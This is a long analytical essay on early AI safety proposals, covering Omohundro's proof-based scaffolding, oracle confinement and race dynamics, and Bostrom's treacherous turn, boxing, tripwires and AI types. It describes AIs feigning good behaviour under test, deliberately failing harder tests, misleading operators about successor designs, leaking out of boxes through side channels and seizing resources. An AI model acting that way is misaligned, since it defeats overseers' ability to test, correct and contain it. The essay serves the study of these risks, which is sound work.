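Chalmers had also suggested a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which people give the first AIs a strong aversion to creating successors and study each generation before allowing the next. He thought this was very far from foolproof. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wanted a mathematical proof at each stage.

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) compared his plan to building a stone arch. A half-finished arch is unstable, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand. In his plan, a sequence of limited AIs serves as the wooden form. People would use the early ones to model human values and systems of government, and to construct proofs that more powerful and less limited successors are safe.

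#### What people have to prove

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, argued that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves, whatever their goals. To prevent this, Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, wanted people to start by proving that an early system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources and reliably shuts down under specified conditions. They would also have to prove that it limits its self-improvement, since it could otherwise rewrite itself until the other proofs no longer applied. As a fallback, the system should shut itself down whenever its surroundings fall outside narrow bounds.

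To prove such things, people write a formal model of the computer, which is an exact description of what it does with each instruction. To show that a program never uses more than a gigabyte of memory, for example, they prove that it starts within the limit, and that if it is within the limit before an instruction, it is still within the limit afterwards. The program therefore never exceeds the limit, even in situations that nobody has tested.

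This works regardless of what the AI wants, but Omohundro warned that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on". An AI that wants to break a limit will look for ways the real machine differs from the model. In his example from cryptography, researchers had shown that a program in one virtual machine could recover a secret key from another that was supposed to be separate, because both left traces in the same part of the processor's memory.

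He therefore wanted AIs to have the goal of obeying their limits, and he also wanted a proof that they would. The goal is not enough by itself, because an AI may fail to find an action that obeys the limit or may understand the limit differently from its builders. For physical machines, even a proof can only establish a probability, since a cosmic ray might change a bit in memory. Redundancy helps with such accidents, as in the Univac I, an early computer that did every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results.

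This work must be repeated for each successor. The successor may run on different hardware, which needs a new model, and it has more freedom, so it needs new limits and a new proof. As in Christiano's first scheme, the earlier AI can search for that proof, and people can check it with a small program they have inspected by hand.

#### How an early error spreads

A fault in the tools can pass from one generation to the next without appearing in any code that people read. Omohundro illustrated this with a trick described by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the UNIX operating system. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions for a machine. Thompson's corrupted compiler adds a secret way in whenever it translates UNIX. When it translates the clean code of a new compiler, it corrupts that compiler in the same way. People could prove that the source code of both UNIX and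 the new compiler is correct and still have a compromised system. Omohundro concluded that they need proofs at every level, starting from the small checker.

A mistake about values could spread in a similar way, and rechecking the proofs would not reveal it. Suppose the first AI models human well-being as how satisfied people say they are. It proves that its successor will never lower this measure, and the checker rightly accepts the proof. The successor then uses the same measure to design a third AI, which has enough freedom to pressure people into saying they are satisfied. Every proof in the chain is valid, but the first AI chose the wrong statement to prove, and that mistake does more damage as the systems become less limited.

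People could prevent this by writing every statement themselves. That is feasible for a limit on memory, but Omohundro expected that defining effective limits for AIs in uncontrolled settings would probably require the help of intelligent systems. Yudkowsky's objection to oracles therefore applies to the later systems in the chain, because people need a machine that already understands what they mean by "safe". Scaffolding still gives people more chances to catch a mistake than a single request for a finished design. They can stop after any system, and the early ones can do useful work under limits that people fully understand.

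In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) insisted on proof. He wrote that an AI that learns morality through reinforcement might be safe, but he could not see how people could become sure enough to deploy it responsibly. He argued that a rigorously correct argument for safety is a mathematical proof. Proof is a strong standard for a program, but for physical machines he promised only a low probability of failure, and people would have to judge by other means whether the model behind that probability is right.

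In a later online comment, Omohundro agreed that proving things directly about transformers, the networks behind current language models, is unlikely to be practical. He had turned to verifying separate software that controls which of a network's actions reach the outside world. This may provide useful containment, but somebody still has to write a rule that separates safe actions from dangerous ones.

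### How the proposals compare

| Premise | Chalmers | Hibbard | Omohundro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | A virtual world may hold early AIs, but not a superintelligence | The learner only reports a model, and simulated AIs gain nothing after the end time | Proofs limit hardware, resources and self-improvement, if the model of the machine is right |
| Honesty | An AI that suspects an audience may put on a show | Simulated AIs should have no motive to deceive users, though their messages may still mislead | A checker catches false proofs, but not a badly chosen statement |
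| Checking | People judge behaviour in a world unlike their own | People inspect the future that a design aims for | A program checks the proofs, and people judge what they mean |
| Time | Simulation and gradual release are slow | Nobody has a feasible way to compute the full system | Every successor needs a new proof |

All three writers recognised that competition could defeat their proposals. Chalmers wrote that competitive forces might lead people to ignore safety constraints, and largely set the practical problem aside. Hibbard thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would use it as a tool of military and economic competition. He hoped his system could alert them to the long-term consequences of decisions made under competitive pressure, but they would have to stop and run the simulations first.

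In his reply to commentators, Chalmers objected that Goertzel's Nanny AI would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time people finished it, somebody would have an ordinary AI one level higher. The same problem is especially clear for scaffolding, which relies on a chain of systems. If each generation takes a year to build and another six months to prove safe, a rival who skips the proofs completes three generations in the three years the careful team needs for two.

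Omohundro wanted an infrastructure that would detect dangerous systems early, preferably before deployment, and prevent them from doing harm. He recognized that this suggests pervasive surveillance, but hoped that intelligent systems could look only for precisely defined dangers while provably keeping everything else private. However, he expected people to need powerful autonomous systems to design this infrastructure. The first teams to follow his plan would therefore probably have to work without the infrastructure's protection.

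## Whether a working oracle would be enough

Most critics of the oracle plan argued that the box would leak or that the answers would mislead. Several writers thought the plan would be insufficient even if the oracle stayed in the box and told only the truth, because other people could still build AI and the project's staff would still have to decide what to do with the answers.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) makes the fullest case. It surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Kaj Sotala had worked at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy had written the 2012 reply to Chalmers on confinement. MIRI published the survey in 2013 because, at 60 pages, it was too long for a journal. A journal version followed in December 2014.

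### A first line of defence

Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a near-consensus that limits imposed on an AI from outside might buy time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a true superintelligence. They therefore gave confinement a modest role, as a safeguard for a team that might create an AGI unexpectedly, without having invested in security. Such an AGI might still be weak enough for a box to hold it, so cheap, off-the-shelf confinement software would help. But they cautioned that a team that ran some elementary software might think it had done its duty.

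They considered oracles a useful stepping stone towards safe AI that acts freely, which is also how the plan's supporters hoped to use them. But they did not think oracles alone could solve the problem, since people could turn one into an agent fairly easily and many would have a reason to. Confinement or oracles would be a general solution only if every successful AGI project adopted them, at least until somebody had built a safe agent.

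Keeping every project's AI confined until someone designs a safe agent is much harder than making one oracle safe. If ten projects each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping their AI confined for that long, the chance that all ten succeed is only 60 per cent, and with twenty projects it falls to 36 per cent. A supporter can reply that the oracle is meant to shorten this period by helping to design the safe agent. The disagreement is then about how long the design would take and how many other projects would have an AGI by then.

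### Why owners would let an oracle act

In the AI-box games, the AI player had to talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected many owners to release an AI without any persuasion, because it would be more useful to them if it could act.

One of Sotala and Yampolskiy's examples was high-speed automated trading, which Yudkowsky had also mentioned in his reply to Karnofsky. Even investors with longer horizons gain by being faster than their competitors. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore expected financial firms to use most advances towards AGI quickly, leaving people little opportunity to vet the decisions.

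They saw the same pressure in warfare. The American military wanted to move from having a human "in the loop", who has to order a robot to fire, to having one "on the loop", who only supervises and can intervene. Operators of some missile-defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. If one side gives its machines more control, the other may have little choice but to do the same.

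Some owners might release an AI for personal reasons. The survey cites James Miller's argument that someone who is dying or losing a war might free even a dangerous AI. If he has a 1 per cent chance of surviving without the AI's help and a 5 per cent chance with it, releasing it is rational as long as he cares mainly about his own life. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) discussed people who might release an AI on ethical grounds, since a few thinkers had raised the question of moral rights for machines. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) added criminals and terrorists, and owners who put an AI in charge of a major corporation.

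Developers do now build agents, including the OpenAI models in the 2026 Hugging Face incident.

These examples are good evidence that people will build many AIs that act, but weaker evidence that they would release a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that the missile systems carried out preprogrammed sequences and were automatic rather than autonomous. A bank that lets a program trade risks its money, while the owner of a superintelligence might risk everyone's life, including his own. An owner who understands this has a strong reason to wait. But the argument still holds if even one owner doesn't believe in the danger or wrongly thinks his own system is safe.

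### Advice that people stop questioning

Owners can also hand over power while keeping the right to refuse every recommendation. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought people might lack the time, motivation or confidence to check what an oracle told them. They cited a discussion of APACHE, a program that gives doctors medical advice. If doctors come to trust the program and routinely follow its advice, a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation may find it increasingly hard to challenge. Officials also have a reason to defer, because they can avoid blame for a bad outcome if they followed the approved procedure.

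Another example was a robot that detects snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always shoot where it points, their decision to shoot is only a formality, and giving the robot its own gun would make little difference.

This worry is less serious if the oracle's answers are true. If an oracle correctly predicts which treatment will keep patients alive longest, a doctor who always follows it does well by that measure. But some patients would prefer a shorter life with less pain, and a true answer about survival does not settle what they should choose. People who habitually defer to an oracle may stop noticing which decisions depend on facts and which depend on what they want.

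### A rival who does not wait

In 2008, Tim Tyler warned in a comment under *Dreams of Friendliness* that a team relying on slow advice might lose to a rival's army of robots. He predicted that as the robots approached, the project's own AI would probably be "screaming to be let out of its box", since releasing it would be the only reasonable way to stop them.

A reader objected that an oracle would not care about the invading robots and would keep answering relevant questions. One reply was that this depends on the oracle's goals. An oracle whose goal is to make as many correct predictions as possible would care, because the robots might switch it off and recycle its parts.

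Another objection applied even if the oracle did not care what happened. If its owners asked how to avoid defeat, it might tell them to immediately run 300,000 lines of code for an agent, or that it was too late to do anything. This is a more serious problem for the plan because it could happen with a perfectly honest oracle. The advice to run the code might be correct, but the owners would have no time to check the code first.

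One reader wrote four paragraphs about a safe AI, then saw Tyler's comment and decided that such an AI would be dangerous *because* it was safe. The reader was frightened that people might have to rush just when they most needed to think carefully.

The reader who suggested that researchers could agree to build only oracles added that Friendly AI is doomed anyway if they will not cooperate. A team that works directly and carefully on a Friendly AI can also lose to a careless rival, so slowness is not a special weakness of oracles. But researchers who cooperate on a Friendly AI can stop cooperating once they have one that can protect people from other AIs, while an agreement to build only oracles has to last indefinitely unless the oracles help them build such an AI.

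It is also hard to say who would have to agree. Another commenter pointed out that most people who work on AI could not build a very powerful one, and that nobody knows in advance which few could. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that a single uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They noted that an AGI project is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme because it needs much less infrastructure. They also noted that nobody has found a clear boundary between ordinary AI and AGI. They still supported regulation, because countries have successfully regulated many other technologies and because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

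The survey also describes Carl Shulman's idea that countries could let a machine inspect their secret projects if it could report only treaty violations. An oracle would suit this task well because the narrow channel that makes it a poor designer would also protect the secrets of countries that kept the agreement.

*Thinking inside the box* warned in 2012 that an oracle gives great power to the people who operate it, and that a race rewards projects that cut corners. These problems make each other worse, because the more power an oracle offers, the more a project gains by being first. Suppose two projects each need a year, and either can save three months by skipping its safety checks. If only one skips them, it finishes three months ahead. If both do, neither gains a lead and both designs go unchecked.

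### Had researchers overlooked the problem?

In January 2018 Sotala complained that discussions of oracles had neglected all this. He was commenting on a LessWrong post, *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction). The post recommended focusing on technical solutions rather than political or societal ones, partly because people seem to have a better record of solving technical problems.

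Sotala gave oracle AI as a counterexample. People had argued at length about whether anyone could box a superintelligence, or build one that would not try to leave its box. But he wrote that even complete success would be useless if other people had reasons to let their own superintelligences out.

Another commenter replied that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already recognised that the world would end if several organisations had an oracle for a significant time. According to this commenter, their actual question was whether a project that had the only oracle for six months could "save the world rather than end it".

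Sotala replied that he could not find this in the papers. He named four, including *Thinking inside the box* and Chalmers's *The Singularity*, and said they discussed only whether containment was feasible. The commenter conceded that the claim was hard to evaluate because, he said, researchers could not have published it in a serious academic journal in the 2010s and would have kept it to blogs and private letters. He thought they avoided saying publicly that one project should quickly gain a decisive advantage, because saying so sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

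Sotala accepted that the commenter probably knew better than he did what researchers thought privately. He said this only made him more frustrated, because popular discussions still treated the difficulty of boxing a superintelligence as the main argument against oracles even though there was a more compelling one.

Sotala somewhat overstated his case about the papers. Chalmers had written that competition might lead people to ignore safety constraints, and the Oxford article included a warning about races. Armstrong had also said on LessWrong that he wanted an oracle to help design a Friendly AI before somebody else built something dangerous, which supports the commenter's account of him. The commenter's claim about everyone is weaker. He did not count Yampolskiy among those who had done useful work on oracles, although Yampolskiy had co-written the published survey that included Sotala's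 point. Sotala was right about the larger omission, since none of these works explains in detail what a project should do with a short lead.

### Six months with the only oracle

The commenter's question is easier to judge with some numbers. Suppose a project has 40 specialists and the only oracle in the world, and expects a rival to have one in 26 weeks. Its answers are true and arrive at once. The schedule might look like this:

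1. **Ask (weeks 1 to 4).** The team asks how close its rivals are, what people would want a powerful agent to protect, and how to build one that protects it. It also has to ask how this agent could stop others from building a dangerous AI, because an agent that only cured diseases would leave that threat in place.
2. **Check (weeks 5 to 14).** The design and its explanation fill 10,000 pages. If two people study every page, at ten pages a day each, the work takes 2,000 person-days, or ten weeks for the whole team. They are looking for questions they worded badly and consequences they forgot to ask about.
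3. **Correct (weeks 15 to 19).** They ask again where they went wrong, and the changes affect half the pages. Checking those takes another five weeks.
4. **Build (weeks 20 to 25).** They build the agent, test it under tight restrictions and decide whether to let it act.

The team has one week left. A second round of corrections as large as the first would put the team four weeks past the deadline, so the team would be under great pressure to decide that the remaining problems were minor.

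*A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* quotes a dialogue that gives a rough idea of how much time caution adds. A character called Coral estimates that a careful project takes at least 50 per cent or two years longer, whichever is less, than a careless one with the same people and tools. She calls this a very optimistic lower bound. Suppose a careless team needs *T* months to build an agent with an oracle's help, and *T* is less than 48. A careful team then needs at least 1.5*T* months. If a careless rival gets its oracle six months after the careful team, the rival finishes after 6 + *T* months, so the careful team can finish first only if *T* is less than 12.

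Instead of building an agent of its own, the team could use the oracle to prevent others from building dangerous AI. The survey attributes to Karnofsky the idea that the first team with a tool AI could become powerful enough to do this. To persuade governments to do it, the team would probably have to show them what the oracle could do. The survey cites Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who thought that regulation might require an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to the public. They also expected that developers might reach full human-level AGI soon afterward, while treaty negotiations would take considerably longer.

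A public demonstration would also show rivals that an oracle is possible and give them a reason to hurry. Keeping the oracle secret may preserve the team's lead, but then 40 people decide what to ask a superintelligence and what to do with the answers. Nobody outside the project can stop them from using it for themselves.

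## Oracles in Bostrom's Superintelligence

A team with the only oracle in the world would have enormous power over everyone else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers this one of the main drawbacks of oracles, though he finds them easier to control than most kinds of AI. He compares them with three other types in Chapter 10. In Chapters 8 and 9, he explains why a superintelligence would probably be dangerous and how people might try to control one. Those chapters also contain an argument against the most obvious way of finding out whether a boxed AI is safe.

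### The treacherous turn

A project could test whether an AI is safe by keeping it in a controlled environment and letting it out only if it behaves in a friendly and responsible way. Bostrom pointed out that an unfriendly AI would also behave well there if it understood its situation, because good behaviour would be its best way of getting out. In what he called a treacherous turn, a weak AI cooperates with people, and does so more convincingly as its intelligence grows. Once it is so powerful that their opposition no longer matters, it turns on them and pursues the goals it had all along.

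Suppose a team thinks an AI is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, and gives it a test that every friendly AI passes. If unfriendly AIs are too simple to hide their aims and pass only one time in ten, a pass raises the probability that this AI is friendly from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent (1/1.1). If unfriendly AIs know what the test is for and always pass, the probability stays at 50 per cent, however often the team repeats the test. Bostrom still kept a place for such tests because misbehaviour during development clearly shows that something is wrong with an AI, even though good behaviour does not show that nothing is wrong.

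A project could wrongly conclude from good evidence that its AI is safe. In Bostrom's scenario, driverless vehicles have fewer accidents as their software improves, and military robots kill fewer civilians. After years of such data, people conclude that smarter AI is safer, and those who predicted disaster have been wrong every time. Then a team tests a general AI in a sealed environment and gets excellent results. The trend was real, but it stops predicting safety once an AI is clever enough to plan around its testers. The team may not notice when that happens, because the AI could deliberately fail the harder tests to hide how much it has improved.

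This argument leaves room for other evidence that an AI is safe, because it applies only to the behaviour of a system that may know people are judging it. Such a system is dangerous if it behaves badly and may be pretending if it behaves well. Bostrom thought an unfriendly AI would be vulnerable when it first realises that it should conceal its intentions, because it cannot have concealed that realisation in advance. He suggested monitoring the AI's internal processes continuously for this moment and keeping a record that cannot be overwritten, in case the AI erases the thought immediately. He warned that this might not work for some neural networks, whose contents are hard to read, and thought this might be a reason to avoid them. Developers later built their most capable systems from neural networks.

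An AI could also carry out a treacherous turn without leaving the box. If it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals, it may not resist being shut down. Bostrom imagined an AI that malfunctions in an interesting way, so that the engineers who examine it believe they have learned something valuable and put too much trust in the next system they design.

This possibility is especially troubling for the oracle plan, because engineers would ask the machine for that kind of insight. An oracle that cares what the successor will do has a reason to answer every earlier question honestly and mislead people only about the successor's design. It has that reason even if it will be destroyed after it answers.

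Some treacherous turns would not involve a long-term plan. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, but later it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Similarly, an oracle that aims to give people satisfying answers might be honest until it learns how to make them less critical.

### What boxing can contribute

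Bostrom wrote that people must have some method of control in place before a system becomes superintelligent. Under the oracle plan, people would therefore have to find a first method without the oracle's help, and it would have to work well enough for them to ask the oracle for a better one.

Bostrom divided the candidate control methods into capability control and motivation selection, which the 2012 analysis had called motivational control. Boxing is a form of capability control. The others are giving the AI incentives to cooperate, limiting its abilities or information, and installing tripwires that shut it down when they detect signs of danger. Motivation selection includes writing down goals or rules directly and giving the AI modest goals that limit the scale of its activities (domesticity). People could also describe a procedure by which the AI works out what its goals should be (indirect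 normativity), or start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent.

Bostrom considered physical confinement easy to do, compatible with most other methods, and usable with AI designs that nobody made with safety in mind. He also thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise. Its main drawbacks are that it makes the AI less useful and may make people overconfident, so he wanted projects to treat it as "icing on the cake".

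People can easily miss a way out of the box. An AI with no transmitter might still send radio signals by moving electrons through its circuits in particular patterns. In 1975 Steven Dompier used this effect in a program for the Altair 8800, an early home computer, to play music on a nearby transistor radio. A metal cage blocks such signals, but Bostrom thought that people who learn of one surprising leak should expect others. He tentatively suggested that people who have been certain *N* times that a system was safe, and wrong every time, should next time give it at most a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being safe, which is 25 per cent after three mistakes.

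Bostrom also advised people to work on each safety measure as if it were the only one, because combining flawed measures can still leave a system unsafe.

One of the incentive schemes, which Bostrom credits to Carl Shulman, could give a boxed AI a reason to cooperate. The project creates secret strings of numbers, then builds the AI to want them. It hands them over one at a time and destroys the rest if the AI tries to seize them. The first string gives the AI 99 per cent of all the utility it can ever have. If cooperating carries less than a 1 per cent risk of losing that string, the AI can expect more than 98.01 per cent (0.99 × 0.99) of its maximum utility. If rebelling carries at least a 2 per cent risk, and losing the string leaves the AI with nothing, it can expect at most 98 per cent. The AI therefore cooperates, because it expects slightly more utility that way.

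Bostrom saw two weaknesses in promising the AI a reward for its work. The AI may doubt that people will keep their promise, and people have to be able to tell whether the work is in their interest. They can often judge a bridge or a proof, but before rewarding the AI for designing a successor, they would have to know whether the design was good, which is what they wanted the oracle's help with.

Tripwires also depend on how people respond to warnings. Even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers switch the AI back on after a warning, either unchanged or with a token change to keep the same warning from recurring.

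### Why oracles are easier to control

Bostrom thought that both kinds of control suited an oracle well, and he considered this a good reason to prefer that the first superintelligence be one. Since people want only an oracle's answers, they can apply every standard boxing method. They can also give it the comparatively simple goal of answering truthfully without manipulating anyone and otherwise affecting the world as little as possible.

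Bostrom warned that an oracle whose goal is to answer as many questions correctly as possible would have a reason to manipulate people into asking easy ones. He therefore suggested giving it a single question, having it shut down once it answers, and resetting it before the next question, as Armstrong had also proposed. People could also tell it to use only a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps.

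Even this modest goal is difficult to specify. The oracle's measure of a small effect has to agree with what people consider small, and, as Armstrong had also noted, an AI that discovers better physics may find that its instructions refer to things that do not exist. An oracle that takes open-ended questions also needs some way to rank true answers by usefulness. Bostrom remarked that someone who asks who will win an election does not want a list of the predicted positions and momentums of nearby particles. He thought that people who could build an oracle that understands ordinary language could probably also build an AI that understands human intentions fairly well.

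If Bostrom is right, the oracle will understand what people mean when they ask for a safe successor. But then Yudkowsky's 2008 objection applies, because the oracle's builders will already have done part of the work they wanted it to do.

Bostrom described a more limited oracle that would avoid some of these difficulties. It accepts only mathematical questions in a formal language, and instantly solves problems that would take all mathematicians a century. He saw it as a stepping stone to a more general superintelligence, though not specifically to a safe one.

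### Getting help from an oracle that nobody trusts

Bostrom thought that people could use an oracle they suspected of lying if they asked it questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, as Christiano had argued in 2010. When checking every answer would take too much work, people can check a random sample. Agreement among several separate oracles also offers some reassurance. But Bostrom added that a dishonest oracle might answer correctly only when it expects people to be able to check, so these methods don't make its uncheckable answers trustworthy.

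He came closest to the oracle plan in the same discussion, where he suggested asking an oracle for help with technical or philosophical problems in designing better motives for AI. He wrote that a hint can be valuable even from a source that people actively distrust. A team with a supposedly safe AI design could ask whether the oracle could find a serious flaw in it and explain the flaw in at most twenty words.

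The word limit greatly restricts how much information the oracle can convey. If it chooses each word from a vocabulary of 10,000, twenty words carry at most 20 × log₂ 10,000 bits, or about 266. A one-megabyte design carries eight million bits, about 30,000 times as many. Bostrom still advised people to ask few such questions and to avoid reading too much of the answers, because a very persuasive AI might need only a few bits to influence them.

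He gave this proposal a single paragraph. Elsewhere in the chapter he observed that an oracle could write the source code for a genie, an AI that carries out commands. In an endnote he added that even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could do this, if people asked it about each binary digit of the first suitable program it thought of. A one-megabyte program would take about eight million questions. He mentioned this to show that the different types of AI can produce one another's results, and did not recommend it as a way to get a safe genie. His wording lets the oracle choose the program, whereas Christiano had arranged his questions so that the AI could not choose among the valid answers.

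#### Is a successor's design easy to verify?

Some parts of a design would pass Bostrom's test. If an oracle supplies a new sorting method for the successor's software, with a proof that it always sorts correctly, a simple program can check the proof. People can also compare a claim about the world with existing data. But the design as a whole fails the test, even if most of its parts pass, because checking it requires a formal definition of friendliness, which Christiano's arbiter also needed and nobody has.

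Asking for flaws works better, but if the oracle reports none, the value of its answer depends on how much the team trusts it. Suppose half the designs a team might submit have a serious flaw, and an honest oracle would find nine in ten of these flaws. If the oracle reports no flaw and the team is certain it is honest, the chance that the design has one falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. If there is an even chance that the oracle is dishonest and conceals every flaw, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 35 per cent.

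A dishonest oracle might also do harm by reporting real flaws. Suppose the team has ten candidate designs, each with a fault. The oracle points out the faults in nine and says it sees nothing wrong with the tenth, the one it wants built. The team can verify every criticism and will probably come to trust the oracle. Choosing one design out of ten takes only about 3.3 bits of influence (log₂ 10), so the twenty-word limit does not prevent it. The team can protect itself by using the oracle's criticisms to repair designs and never choosing a design because the oracle didn't criticize it.

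### Previewing a sovereign

Bostrom returned to oracles in chapter 13, in about two pages on whether people should approve an AI's plans before it acts. He imagined a project to launch a sovereign, an AI that pursues broad goals without waiting for commands. The project's developers first build an oracle whose only purpose is to predict what the sovereign would do. The oracle could show pictures of the future, statistics about how well people are living and the life stories of a few typical people. It could also point out things nobody had thought to ask about. If the future looks terrible, the developers discard the sovereign's code and try again.

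This resembles Hibbard's 2012 system, except that a superintelligent oracle makes the forecast. People still write the design, so the oracle has less control over it than in the four-step plan. But Bostrom assumed for the sake of the example that the project already had a safe oracle, so he does not explain how to get one.

Bostrom thought that, on balance, people should use such a preview if they could, but he saw drawbacks. Rival groups that might have accepted the sovereign's judgement in advance could reject it once they knew the result, and people who can adjust every detail might design a future with no room for surprise or growth. He suggested giving the reviewer a simple veto that could be used only a few times before the project ended.

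A limited veto also reduces the risk of approving a disastrous design that looks good in the preview. A team that keeps redesigning the sovereign until it likes the preview gradually selects for such designs. For example, if 2 per cent of disastrous designs look good in the preview and every design the team can come up with is disastrous, the chance that one gets through is about 6 per cent with three attempts and about 87 per cent with a hundred.

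Katja Grace (2014) raised a deeper problem in *Superintelligence 15*, which introduced the chapter to an online reading group on LessWrong. She was discussing a genie that describes its plan before carrying it out, but her point also applies to an oracle. The future is too large to describe in full, so the machine has to choose what to mention. If it doesn't know that people would hate a feature, it has no reason to mention that feature. Grace concluded that a preview helps only when the machine knows which features might bother people but isn't sure whether they would.

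A separate oracle improves the odds if it understands something about people that the sovereign does not. Bostrom considered adding another tool to examine an oracle's proposals and show people their consequences. He noted that this tool would also have to be a superintelligent oracle that people trusted, so the problem of trust would remain. Having several oracles review each other's work would not help if they all shared the same faulty idea of a good solution.

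### Comparing the four types

Bostrom set oracles beside genies, sovereigns and tools of the kind that Karnofsky had defended in 2012.

| Type | Can people box it? | Can they give it modest goals? | A danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | Its operators may misuse it or ask foolish questions |
| Genie | Partly, if it works only inside a limited space | Partly | As for an oracle, and it has to understand people's wishes better |
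| Sovereign | No | Mostly not | People have to get its goals right on the first attempt |
| Tool | Perhaps, depending on how it works | It is supposed to have no goals | Its search may find harmful plans or start to act like an agent |

If only the first two columns mattered, an oracle would be safer than a genie and a genie safer than a sovereign. But Bostrom thought several of the apparent differences were small. An oracle can give instructions that achieve whatever a genie would have achieved. A good genie has to follow the intention behind a command, and a superintelligent one can also predict the next command, so it is close to being a sovereign. A new command can stop a genie after a harmless mistake, but a genie whose final goal is to carry out the previous command would ignore the new one.

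Bostrom also saw little reason to put a genie in a sealed workshop. People could ask an oracle for a blueprint, inspect it and build the thing themselves, which is slower but lets them keep the AI in a stronger box. This argument is good for a machine part but weaker for a superintelligent agent, whose blueprint people may be unable to judge by inspection.

#### Who holds the power

The main argument against oracles concerns the people in charge of them. Bostrom wrote that an oracle could give its operators a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world, and that they might use it selfishly or unwisely. Using an oracle could also be extremely dangerous for the operators themselves. He thought it might matter a great deal which questions people ask, in what order, and who sees the answers. One precaution would be to have the oracle refuse to answer when it predicts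 that its answer would lead to a catastrophe, by some rough definition.

A sovereign could be less vulnerable to its owners. Its designers might build it to resist changes to its goals and describe those goals so abstractly that nobody knows in advance whom they will favour. Bostrom compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. Rival groups might then agree more easily. But these measures protect people only after the designers have chosen the goals fairly and written them correctly, and somebody has to control the project until then.

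Clay Farris Naff, a science writer in the reading group, imagined an aggressive and narcissistic man in charge of an oracle or genie. He thought such people were common enough, and that institutions normally restrain them. He therefore wanted the machine to have some independence, so that it could refuse a genocidal command. Another member replied that a later chapter of the book discusses how an AI might take everyone's values into account, which would stop one person's values from dominating. A third compared the problem to a nuclear launch that requires several people to act together. He worried that an AI with human rivals would only have to turn them against each other.

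The operators control the oracle at an especially sensitive point, when they decide what the successor should want, so they could secretly ask for one that serves them. Requiring several people to approve each question would make this harder but would also slow the project.

Grace suggested arranging the types of AI along two scales: how strongly the AI pursues goals, and how much people still decide what it does. The two can partly replace each other, since somebody has to direct the work. Like Tallinn, she worried about the competitive disadvantage of making a machine wait for people, especially when supervision mostly protects against rare disasters. The disadvantage is small if people check in once a day, but large if they have to understand every decision.

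Bostrom concluded that identifying the safest type of AI would require more research. He saw an obvious appeal in oracles because they allow more methods of control, but he thought the power they would give their operators made the ranking uncertain.

### When a tool starts to plan

Tools look safer than oracles because ordinary programs have no goals. Bostrom agreed that a spreadsheet has no hidden goal of taking over the world. But ordinary software often fails to behave as its programmers intended, so he thought it was safe largely because it cannot do much.

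Bostrom mentioned nuclear early-warning systems as a possible exception. In November 1979 a computer problem led the North American air defence command to report a full-scale Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. These systems could have caused a disaster just by giving people false information. In 1979, radar data showed the Americans that no attack was under way. A team that gets a design for a superintelligence from an oracle may have no independent data to check it against.

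In his argument about more capable tools, Bostrom notes that programmers solve a problem they do not fully understand by defining what counts as success and letting the program search for a solution. As the search becomes more powerful and general, it can go wrong in two ways. First, it may find a solution that meets the definition but does harm, even if the program only reports it and a person carries it out. Second, the program may also have to plan how to search, including which data to gather and how to use its computing power. A sufficiently clever program might then find that the best plan begins with getting more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. If the program carries out this part of its plan to answer the question, it has become an agent, although nobody meant to build one.

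Even simple searches produce strange results. Researchers once used an evolutionary program, which keeps varying its most successful designs, to create an oscillator without a capacitor, a part that had seemed essential. They first thought the winning circuit should not work. It turned out to be a makeshift radio receiver that used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from computers in the same laboratory.

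The circuit is strong evidence for the first problem, because it met the researchers' definition in a way they had not intended. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the program did not predict anything or plan how to get what it needed. Bostrom thought that a program would probably need a model of the world at least as rich as a normal adult's before it could conceive of taking over. Many useful tools will never have such a model, but an oracle that can design a safe superintelligence almost certainly would. The tools his argument least clearly covers are therefore the least useful for the oracle plan.

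A member of the reading group objected that designing an AI is not "a random shot in the dark", and could not see what problem remained if the AI's only goal was to answer questions correctly and do nothing else. Yudkowsky had already shown in 2008 how hard it is to specify "nothing else". Designers may be able to enforce much of this restriction by sealing the machine and fixing the number of steps it may take. This would largely address the danger that the AI acts on its own, but its recommendations could still be dangerous.

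Bostrom thought it might be better to build an agent on purpose than to have one emerge by accident, because designers could keep its goals separate from its beliefs and would know where to inspect those goals. This is an advantage only if designers can build an AI with that separation. Today's language models do not store their goals in one place where people can read them.

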